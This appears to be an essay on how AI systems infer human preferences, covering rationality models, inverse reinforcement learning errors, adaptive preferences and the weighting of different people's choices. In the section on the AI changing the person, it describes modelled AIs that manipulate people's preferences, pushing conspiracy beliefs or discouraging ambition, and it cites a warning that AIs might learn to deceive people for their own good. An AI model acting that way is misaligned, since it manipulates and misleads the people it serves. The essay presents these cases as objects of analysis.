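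The second row helps Ada as long as her most common choice in each situation is the right one. Suppose instead that the variable tariff has a low introductory price, and she picks it seven times out of ten because she doesn't notice the later increase. Lowering β won't correct this mistake, because at every positive β the Boltzmann rule treats the most common choice as the favourite.

To see why the discount rate matters so much, suppose that someone adds a bonus to Ada's reward function for reaching a situation and a matching charge for leaving it. In symbols, the addition is

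γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, Φ gives the bonus attached to each situation, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each period of delay. Along any course of action, the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on where Ada starts. She would therefore behave in the same way with or without them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour can never reveal whether such terms are present, however much data the AI has. If the AI uses a slightly different γ, they no longer cancel. And because Φ can be as large as one likes, even a tiny difference in γ can leave something that swamps Ada's real preferences.

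In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of the person's actions, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The distance between the two can be about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all courses of action identically. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had presumed that an almost correct discount rate would lead to almost correct recommendations.

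These are worst cases, because the proofs allow the person to have any reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions might restore the guarantees, provided the true one isn't excluded. Still, the results suggest that designers who worry mainly about β are worrying about the wrong parameter, at least when the AI serves one person. The last row of the table is partly about opportunity. If one in five of Ada's buses never arrives and the AI assumes they all arrive, it has the wrong model of what happens when she walks to the stop.

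### Modelling the mistakes

One repair is to model specific mistakes and infer them together with the person's preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. When k is 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

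In one simulation, people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The model calculates how probable many different combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise are, given the path a person takes. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, for instance, the model also allows for the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

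In one case, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without this kind of impatience inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent chose the café. Evans and colleagues treat this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Their other experiments support the model better. When 120 people already had evidence that the person preferred the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the path.

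Agreement with human opinion shows only that the model reasons somewhat as people do. People may be wrong about someone like Ada, and nobody could check the answer with the walker, who was imaginary. The method also requires designers to think of each mistake in advance. If they know little about Ada's life, they may leave out the mistakes that matter most to her.

Another refinement replaces the single β with one for each feature of the options. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for people who teach robots by demonstration and may overlook some of what they care about. The robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on a neglected feature, then interprets them using a high β for that feature and a low β for the others. It assumes that the same reward function underlies both rounds of demonstrations. If Ada compares only monthly prices, an AI will infer from her choices that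 she doesn't mind long contracts. It will then get the ratio between her two dislikes wrong, though it could still infer that ratio correctly when she was careless about everything. The AI could ask her to choose again while looking at the contract lengths.

### Measuring competence

If behaviour reveals only the product of β and the utility gap, the AI can find β by watching the person pursue a goal whose value it already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), using simulated people moving through grids of coloured squares. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that best explained the answers. The robot then had to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of the person's feedback.

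The feedback was a demonstration, a choice between two paths, or a signal to stop the robot. When the simulated person was highly error-prone, the robot did much better with the estimated β than with the usual default of 1, and about as well as with the true value. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

To see why, suppose the AI thinks Ada is equally likely to prefer the fixed-price tariff by 2 units or the variable-price tariff by 2 units, and she picks the variable one by mistake. If the AI assumes a β of 0.5, the probability it gives to her true preference falls from 50 percent to 27 percent. With a β of 1 it falls to 12 percent, and with a β of 3 to about 0.25 percent, so undoing one slip would take a lot of later evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that whenever a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially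 as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward function fits best at any assumed β.

They therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess low. This is good advice for an AI that serves one person, since it keeps the AI from becoming too sure, but it works less well when the AI compares people. If Ada's product is 1 and the AI guesses a β of 0.25, it will infer a gap of 4, twice the true one, and overstate how much she cares relative to Ben.

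An estimated β also reduced the robot's losses when simulated people were systematically short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic, because no value of β could imitate that bias well. Even where it helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better.

The researchers also studied seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. They estimated β for each goal from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons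 only when people were competent. An AI that finds Ada struggling with the electricity company's website would probably learn more by asking her to choose between two plain summaries than by watching her use the site.

The study included only seven people, and it compared types of feedback, not rich and poor people. The method also depends on people adopting a goal they are given. Ada might play a game with coloured squares very well on a quiet afternoon and still make mistakes with her own bills at midnight.

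### People who are still learning

Competence also changes with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, considers an AI that watches someone learning by trial and error what is good for them. The AI sees each choice but not the resulting reward, which only the person sees.

The first case is a person whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. In the simple version, where the same options come up each time, an AI that always recommends the person's previous choice does almost as well as the person. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the AI's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But the AI can't be sure of learning anything about the options the person rejects. Someone who eats the same lunch every day may love it and dislike everything else, or may like all lunches equally.

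They then consider a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. Such a person keeps trying inferior options, and picks the better ones among them more often. The AI can therefore recover the size of every gap. For any two options a and b, its estimate is

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β)·ln(share of choices that were a / share that were b)

The average error shrinks towards zero as the person learns, but more slowly if the person rarely chooses some options. Two further guarantees for this kind of person have been conjectured but not proved.

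So mistakes can be useful evidence. If Ben always chose his favourite tariff, the AI would know which one it was but not how much he cared. Ada's occasional mistakes help the AI infer how strong her preferences are, but only if it knows how error-prone she is, because the formula divides by β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their Boltzmann learner isn't a good model of human limits, because its estimates must eventually become perfectly accurate. People also need the opportunity to learn by trial. Ben can try a tariff for three months and absorb any loss, but Ada may not be able to afford the experiment. She may keep choosing the same mediocre tariff, and an AI that assumes people have learned by now will infer that it is her favourite.

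### Does poverty lower competence?

So far Ada's lower β has been an assumption. Some psychologists and economists argue that poverty itself makes people choose less well, because worrying about money uses up attention. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall how they would pay for a car repair, then gave them reasoning puzzles and a test of attention. When the repair cost $150, poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did much worse, by the equivalent of about 13 IQ points. They also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India, who solved about 25 percent more puzzles after the harvest, when they had money, than before it.

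Later evidence is mixed. Wicherts and Scholten (2013), in a comment on the study, reanalysed the mall experiments without dividing the shoppers into two income groups, and the finding no longer held. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to take tests shortly before or shortly after payday, and found no difference in cognitive performance or decision quality. In a related laboratory experiment, people who had few guesses in a word game then did worse on a test of attention. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated that experiment for a large 2018 review of social science experiments and did not replicate the result.

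A field experiment gives the idea some support. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2021), Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues paid some low-income factory workers in India part of their wages earlier than others. The workers paid early produced 7 percent more, or 0.11 standard deviations, and made fewer careless mistakes. The effects were concentrated among those who were shortest of money. The effect on output is much smaller than the effect in the mall, and the experiment concerns attention at work, not how well people choose for themselves.

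Money worries probably sometimes lower some people's competence, but this evidence is far too weak to justify giving Ada a low β because of her income. It would be better to estimate her β from her own behaviour and let it vary with things like sleep and time pressure, which affect Ben too.

The payday study also found that people were more impatient about money just before payday, though not about when to do unpleasant work. This suggests that they were short of cash, not that they cared less about the future. An AI that watched them only just before payday could easily infer the wrong discount rate, which is the kind of error that Skalse and Abate found dangerous.

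### What power-invariant inference can still mean

Power-invariant inference assumes there is a fact about where a person's values stop and their mistakes begin. If there is, an AI can't infer it from behaviour without normative assumptions, so it can satisfy the requirement only relative to some view of what counts as a mistake.

The AI should make the same assumptions about everyone's competence. If it treats Ada's late fee as an oversight, it should treat Ben's unused gym membership as one too, unless it has evidence about them as individuals. Otherwise a designer's beliefs about poor people could enter the inference as assumptions about competence. This could hurt Ada. If the AI overrates her competence, it will mistake her slips for wishes, and if it underrates her competence, it may override choices she meant.

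If the AI doesn't know a person's β, it should also report uncertainty about how much that person cares. If it knows only that Ada's β is between 0.25 and 1, her product of 1 means that her gap could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The AI has measured Ben's β, and his gap is 2. It has no grounds for saying that Ada and Ben differ, and a reasonable version of the requirement would forbid it from saying so until it has evidence that their values can't be the same. An AI that assumes Ada's β is 1 and reports a gap of 1 violates this requirement.

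Designers could check part of this directly by adapting the method of Ghosal and colleagues. They could give people with different incomes, schooling and working hours the same goal, let them pursue it in their usual conditions, and see whether the AI infers the same goal for all of them. If it consistently infers a weaker or different goal for people like Ada, its model of how they choose is wrong, because the researchers set the goal. Inferring the same goal for everyone would be less conclusive, since people may pursue their own goals with more or less care than one they were assigned.

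## Values that power or powerlessness has shaped

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI to allocate places on a training course for supervisors. Ada wanted to become a supervisor when she started work there. Her managers passed her over four times, and she now says she doesn't want the job. The AI has allowed for her options and her mistakes, so it correctly infers that she has lost the ambition, rather than hiding it because she thinks it's hopeless.

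Power-invariant inference allows the AI to take Ada at her word, because the requirement covers people who have the same values but different power, and here power has changed the values. An accurate AI infers the values a person has after her actual history of having more or less power. Anyone who thinks the AI should act on other values, such as those Ada would have if her managers had been fair, has to say which history to imagine and why that one should count.

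### Sour grapes

An old fable tells of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to ask why justice should consist in satisfying people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects not to get them, yet a utilitarian of the kind Elster has in mind would see no loss in keeping them from him, since he thinks they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive.

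Suppose promotion was once worth 5 units to Ada, but her managers' refusals have reduced that to 1, while it has always been worth 3 to Ben. An AI that gives them equal weight would once have offered Ada the place on the course. It now offers the place to Ben, so the managers' refusals have given it a reason to refuse her again.

According to the preface to the 2016 edition, Elster thinks utilitarianism fails in two ways when people's preferences adapt to what they can get. If preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so utilitarianism would give no guidance. And satisfying an adapted preference isn't good enough, because the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach would still have been better off with them.

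According to Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Elster's definition of adaptive preferences covers only people who once wanted something and gave it up through a process they neither chose nor noticed. It excludes changes that come from learning, deliberately shaping one's own character, or someone else's manipulation. Elster also offers a partial test: if a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the want. Ben's wish to stay out of management passes this test if he has turned down two promotions. Ada's can't pass, because nobody has offered her a promotion. That doesn't prove her preference is adaptive, since some people with no chance of promotion wouldn't want it anyway.

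Nussbaum, a philosopher who, like Sen, works on the capability approach, objects that adaptation is often healthy. Children give up the wish to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes have the same structure as the fox's. She argues that other cases are worse because people have stopped wanting something they have a right to, such as political equality. To tell the cases apart, an AI would need a view about which goods matter, and it can't get one from the history of Ada's preferences. Ada probably has a right to fair consideration for promotion, but she may not have a right to the promotion itself.

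Sen's examples also include people who never wanted what they lacked, because they had always gone without it or had learned that such things weren't for them. Nussbaum reports that he used a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Respondents rated their health but weren't asked what they wanted, so the widows may have valued good health as much as anyone but judged their own by a lower standard. Either way, an AI that learned from their ratings would underestimate their needs.

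Privilege can have the opposite effect. Nussbaum notes that people who are used to being looked after may be unusually unhappy when the care stops. If Ben has always had a private office, he may hate sharing one. An AI that looks for adaptation only among the poor will correct Ada's low expectations but not Ben's high ones.

Two women Nussbaum met in India judged their mistreatment differently. Vasanti, who spent years with a violent husband, always thought the violence was bad but didn't see it as a violation of her rights. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and didn't think this was bad at all. Nussbaum also spoke to malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had not considered their living conditions unhealthy before a government programme. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity and did not want to go back to their old way of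 life. This is some evidence that they had been missing something, although people who have been through a programme will tend to judge it by standards they learned there.

Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses. One is to treat all existing preferences alike, which means accepting Jayamma's wages because she accepts them. The other is to ignore what people want and rely on an independent argument about what is good. Nussbaum instead starts from a list of central goods, gives people's desires a supporting role in justifying the list, and aims to make the goods available without requiring anyone to use them. The warehouse's AI could easily follow the last part by offering Ada a place on the course and letting her decline.

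Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses adaptive preferences to argue against aligning AI with revealed preferences. People may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. An AI that serves those preferences would act on data that reflect "entrenched discrimination". Gabriel says that adding the person's stated intentions wouldn't help. In Ada's case, they match her behaviour. His argument shows that accurate inference isn't enough, but it doesn't provide an alternative.

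### The charge of disrespect

If an AI discounts what Ada says because she has been badly treated, it takes away some of the little say she has, while Ben's preferences count in full because life has gone well for him. Power would then shape what Ada wants and also reduce how much her wants count.

The philosopher Serene Khader has developed the best-known version of this worry. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she criticises theories on which people count as autonomous only if they have decent social conditions or believe in their own equality. An autonomous choice gives others a reason to respect it. If a theory makes oppressed people less autonomous by definition, it gives others less reason to respect their choices, and so permits paternalism towards the people it was meant to help.

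One of Khader's examples is a teenage girl who leaves school to marry. Perhaps no decent jobs are open to girls who finish school, or the school is violent, and marriage is her one realistic way out of poverty. An outsider may mistake her choice for a sign that she has absorbed a low view of herself. A policy to raise her educational ambitions would then address the wrong problem, and one that blocked the marriage could be disastrous for her. Khader thinks people in such positions often judge the consequences of a change better than outsiders do, since they have to live with them.

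Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe they might change after examining it and experiencing better conditions. The definition doesn't require the person to be irrational or to lack autonomy.

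She also lists mistakes that outsiders make, and an AI could make all of them about Ada. It might read Ada's refusal as a settled preference when she is only choosing the best of her poor options. It might miss a trade-off. If supervisors have to stay for evening meetings and she has nobody to look after her children, she may be giving up one good thing to protect another. Or it might mistake a different way of living for a deprived one, when she cares more about her choir than about authority.

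The reviewer raises two objections. First, Khader argues that denying people's autonomy has bad effects, but that doesn't show they are autonomous. Second, if the girl chose sensibly among bad options, it is unclear why anyone should call her preference adaptive, since only her circumstances need to change. The second objection seems right, and it means that many supposed cases of adaptation belong with the constrained choices discussed earlier. Khader admits that the hard cases for her theory are people who still don't want to flourish after discussion.

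Her remedy is for outsiders to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives. In the warehouse case, that means asking Ada why she doesn't want the job, fixing whatever she mentions, and asking again. Or Ada could try the job for a month. But if she enjoyed it, would that show what she had wanted all along, or would the job have given her a new desire?

### Does power change values or expose them?

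Lotteries are a useful test of whether money changes people's values because they hand it out more or less at random. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) followed British lottery winners over time. After a win, people tended to move to the political right and become less egalitarian, and larger wins had larger effects. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed American winners and found a narrower effect. Winning more made people more hostile to inheritance taxes, and perhaps slightly more so to redistribution, but had little effect on their broader views about inequality or the role of government.

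Someone's vote can change without their values changing. A winner who always wanted to keep as much money as possible has a new reason to oppose an inheritance tax. An AI that inferred new values from the vote would make the mistake of ignoring opportunity. The decline in egalitarian attitudes is better evidence that values changed, but the American results suggest that the change may be shallow.

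Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, found a larger effect among squatters near Buenos Aires. The state set out to buy the land and give the squatters legal title. Some original owners accepted payment and others went to court, so neighbours who had arrived in the same way ended up with or without titles for reasons unrelated to them. Those with titles scored 20 percent higher on an index of pro-market beliefs, such as that a person can succeed without the support of a large group. Some of these are beliefs about how the world works, and a title may have given people good evidence for them. Even so, ownership seems to have changed what people thought as well as what they could do.

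Sometimes an apparent difference in values disappears with further study. In *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (2012), Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle used large representative samples in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (2015) and mostly found the reverse, including more giving and volunteering among the better off. In *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (2017), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes with varying contents to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of the envelopes. But once the researchers allowed for the pressures of poverty and for how much more a given sum matters to a poor household, they found no difference in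 how much the two groups cared about others.

Some psychologists think that power over other people mainly reveals traits a person already had. In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power*, Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) sat some students in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair, then let them divide tasks between themselves and someone else. In the professor's chair, students who tended to look after others took on more of the work, and students who tended to keep track of favours given and received took on less. This pattern couldn't arise if power made everyone more selfish. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) reported five experiments in which people who felt powerful conformed less to others' opinions and, when negotiating, relied more on their own cooperative or competitive leanings than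 on the opponent's reputation.

If this is right, the AI can learn more about Ben from his behaviour than about Ada from hers. In the model of Walker and colleagues, which adds the pressure of a situation to a person's own inclination, power would reduce the pressure. The AI should then be less confident about what Ada values, even where she and Ben have the same options. But sitting in a particular chair or remembering being in charge is a weak substitute for real authority, and this field has had serious replication failures. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported in 2010, from a study of 42 people, that those who adopted expansive postures differed from those who adopted cramped ones in hormones and willingness to take risks. In *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people and found that expansive postures made them feel more powerful but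 had no effect on hormones or behaviour.

Money and property probably change some political attitudes. The evidence that power exposes character is weaker, and none of these studies followed people long enough to show how years of authority affect them. An AI therefore can't reliably infer from Ada's present values what she would have valued if she had had more power.

### What a person would want if they knew more

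Another approach is to ask what the person would want if they had better information and more ability. The most ambitious version is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred won't just hand him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

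Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also imagine them growing up further together, since people develop by interacting. It would then act where the resulting wishes agree.

Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far to trust the result, and calls them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, for example if a better-informed Ada might or might not want promotion. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would resent being passed over but also regret getting the job. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. It is short if she would readily agree once told that supervisors get fixed shifts, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

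Inferring what a person would want if she were better informed works best when her adaptation rests on a false belief. If Ada lost interest in promotion because she thinks the company never promotes people like her, and it has just changed its policy, the AI only needs to add that fact. The method works less well when the adaptation comes from lifelong habit, since someone can know all the facts and still not care about her own comfort. Gabriel makes a related point about informed preferences, drawing on Hume's argument that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself. Yudkowsky's version also includes people's wish to be better than they are, but that wish may itself have adapted. If Ada grew up believing that a good woman doesn't give orders, an AI that helped her become the person she wishes she were could make her more deferential.

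**Strong and clear volitions.** In CEV, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Agreement increases as individuals back their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose each person contributes the strength of their wish multiplied by its clarity. Ten people with a strength of 2 and a clarity of 1 would contribute 20 in total and prevail over sixty people with a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.3, who would contribute 18.

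This favours people whose views are clearer after extrapolation, even if they are muddled today. If Ada is muddled because she has never had time to think about her career, the AI imagines her with that time, and the muddle may disappear. Ben's advantage from education should then shrink or vanish. But muddle that comes from conflicting loyalties may survive any amount of thought, and powerless people may have more of it because their circumstances force them to choose between goods that others can combine. Spread may also be greater for people about whom the AI has less data. In both cases, a person's wishes would count for less because of their position, which power-invariant weighting forbids.

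Counting how strongly people feel can also help the weak. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of animal welfare. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. That outcome depends on the rules by which extrapolated people would bargain, and according to Arbital, bad rules could let a malicious 1 percent dictate terms to everyone else.

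**Which abilities should the AI add, and in what order?** Arbital lists three things to add: knowledge, consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge with some self-control. It acknowledges that the third raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The order could matter too. If the AI first gives the imagined Ada confidence, she takes the job, makes friends among the supervisors and comes to like being in charge, so she stays even after she learns how much paperwork the job involves. If she learns about the paperwork first, she may never apply, and she grows into someone who is glad she didn't. Both versions of Ada are well informed and confident, but they disagree. Yudkowsky counts such disagreement as spread, which is a reason for the AI to be cautious and leave options open. That is sensible, but the method may have no answer in the cases where power has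 influenced a person most.

A person who gained enough ability might want things that their present self would reject. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolating a person far enough could produce a being too powerful and alien for us to understand. If such future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could grasp, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. More generally, it should be easier for distant selves to veto an action than to demand one.

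The rule protects Ada from strange impositions, but it also makes CEV slow to help her. Undoing adaptation usually means taking positive action that the person hasn't asked for, and the rule requires the most agreement and the shortest distance for such action. People who are already doing well need fewer positive actions.

Imagining a person with more competence, such as more knowledge or faster thinking, is also different from imagining them with more influence. If authority over others changes people, an AI that imagined Ada as a powerful manager might learn what managers want rather than what she wants. It would be safer to imagine her with more knowledge and better options but no more control over anyone else. This can't be a complete solution, because growing up together involves status and leadership, and the AI would have to decide how much of either to include.

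For ordinary human relationships, Yudkowsky recommends a much stricter limit. A friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point at which the person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. An AI that allocates training places is much closer to the friend, and Khader's concerns apply to it in full. According to Arbital, CEV is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

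Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers stop treating aggregated human preferences as the target. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it follow people's preferences only where those limits allow. This would stop an AI from lying to Ada to keep her content. But the AI could honestly serve either her old ambition or her new indifference, so the proposal doesn't determine which it should serve.

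### When the AI changes the person

So far, Ada's values have changed before the AI arrived. But an assistant that teaches her new skills, finds money for her or handles her paperwork changes her power, and may change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another.

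In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that chooses actions by adding up the ratings he gives at each step will always convert him if it plans over more than two steps.

An AI that reasons the same way could cause sour grapes on purpose. Suppose the warehouse's AI maximises Ada's total reported satisfaction, and supervisors' jobs are scarce. While she is ambitious and frustrated, she reports 3 units a week. If she gave up her ambition, she would report 5. Discouraging her takes 10 units off the total once, so the AI makes up the loss in five weeks and gains from her wanting less after that. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first. They prove that an AI that plans far enough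 ahead will change the person's reward function if their average reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

They compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count.

| Notion of alignment | Evaluation the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Encourages the AI to make people easier to satisfy |
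| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people to develop better values than they otherwise would |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
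| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral judgement from the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a privileged reward. Their example of a frustrated poet, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows why choosing one self isn't enough. A man's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would hate being a poet. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into a life that his later self can't stand.

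Several of these notions take the world without the AI as their baseline, but that baseline isn't neutral for Ada. Without the AI, her managers would keep passing her over, so her "natural" preferences are the ones that unfair treatment produces. Serving her initial preferences has the same problem if the warehouse installed the AI after her managers had turned her down four times, because those refusals would already have shaped what she wanted.

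The last notion in the table, ParetoUD, requires that every self the person could become regard the AI's behaviour as at least as good as inaction. Among the behaviours that meet this requirement, the AI looks for one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The AI can't enrol Ada on the course against her will, because her present self objects. Offering her a place she can decline might well be allowed, since her present self loses nothing and an ambitious self gains. This is close to Nussbaum's idea of providing opportunities without insisting that people use them. But the AI can't even ask Ada a fifth round of questions about promotion if she would find them humiliating.

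These results come from small constructed examples and show what an ideal optimiser would do under each rule, not what deployed systems do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work when preferences change. They point out that people help one another acceptably without such a definition.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should control how AI systems influence preferences over time instead of searching for a fixed target. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. Ada may have dropped the goal of promotion but still value achievement as much as ever. An AI that tracked her values, and not only her goals, could detect this and offer her other ways to achieve something.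 It would also have less need to guess at the person she might have been.

Kanwal and Tran want changes in a person's preferences to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by the person on reflection. Making Ada give up her ambition would fail their tests on manipulation and empowerment, even if she later said she was happier. Persuading her to apply again might pass, but only if the AI did so honestly. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI rewarded for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, because inflated confidence keeps them motivated. If Ada's real chance of promotion is one in ten, the AI should tell her so, even if she then decides she doesn't want the job.

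## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Even an AI that knew exactly which of Ada's values to serve would have to weigh them against Ben's whenever a decision affected them both. Suppose they live in the same building, and an AI decides whether to spend the repair fund on a laundry room, which Ada prefers, or a bike shed, which Ben prefers. To add up what each option is worth to them, the AI has to measure both preferences in the same unit.

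People's choices don't supply a common scale for their preferences. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function summarises a person's choices between gambles. If Ada is indifferent between getting the laundry room for certain and a coin toss between the bike shed and a full refurbishment, the laundry room is halfway between the other two on her scale. This compares her own gains with one another, and her utilities would describe the same choices if they were all multiplied by ten. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, conclude that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that one person's preference is twice as strong as another's.

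Under the Boltzmann rule, people choose more consistently when they have more at stake. But from their choices we can infer only the product of β (how carefully they choose) and the utility gap between options, so a consistent chooser may care a lot or just be careful. Consistency alone therefore can't be used to compare how much people care. Scaling up a person's utilities has the same effect as giving them a larger welfare weight, so a designer who picks a unit for each person is also picking their weights.

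### Competence as a hidden weight

Suppose that Ada and Ben would each gain one unit from getting their way, on a scale common to both. Ben answers the AI's questions at his desk, with a β of 3, and Ada answers between shifts, with a β of 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the results follow from the Boltzmann rule, not from any study. The AI infers a gap of 3 for Ben and 0.5 for Ada. If it adds these up, the bike shed wins by 2.5, although the true totals are equal.

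An AI that treats everyone's β as 1 is in effect maximising

Σ βᵢuᵢ(x)

which is the weighted sum with β in place of the welfare weight. The designer may have promised equal weights, but Ben's is six times Ada's because he chooses more reliably.

RLHF also favours the shed, though it pools comparisons instead of computing a separate utility for each person. Ben picks the shed 95.3 percent of the time, and Ada picks it by mistake 37.8 percent of the time. If each makes half the comparisons, the shed wins 66.5 percent of them. Ben's rate is 45 points above an even split and Ada's is only 12 points below it, so it takes about 3.7 people like Ada to offset one like Ben, compared with six in the raw sum. Pooling limits Ben's advantage because nobody can choose correctly more than 100 percent of the time. But if only the two of them answer, the shed still wins unless Ada cares more than six times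 as much as Ben does.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same average effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and doing what that person chooses, provided the questions in training match those in use. In effect, the AI asks Ada half the time, and she gives the wrong answer more than a third of those times. If everyone chose perfectly, the procedure would become a vote count, and neither competence nor the strength of anyone's preference would affect it.

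The same team fitted preferences to real choices in four domains. People's preferences differed mostly in direction when they judged chatbot responses and dilemmas about accidents, and mostly in strength for kidney allocation and food donations. But the researchers estimated strength from each person's own choices, so some of the differences in strength may be differences in reliability.

### How much pooling can lose

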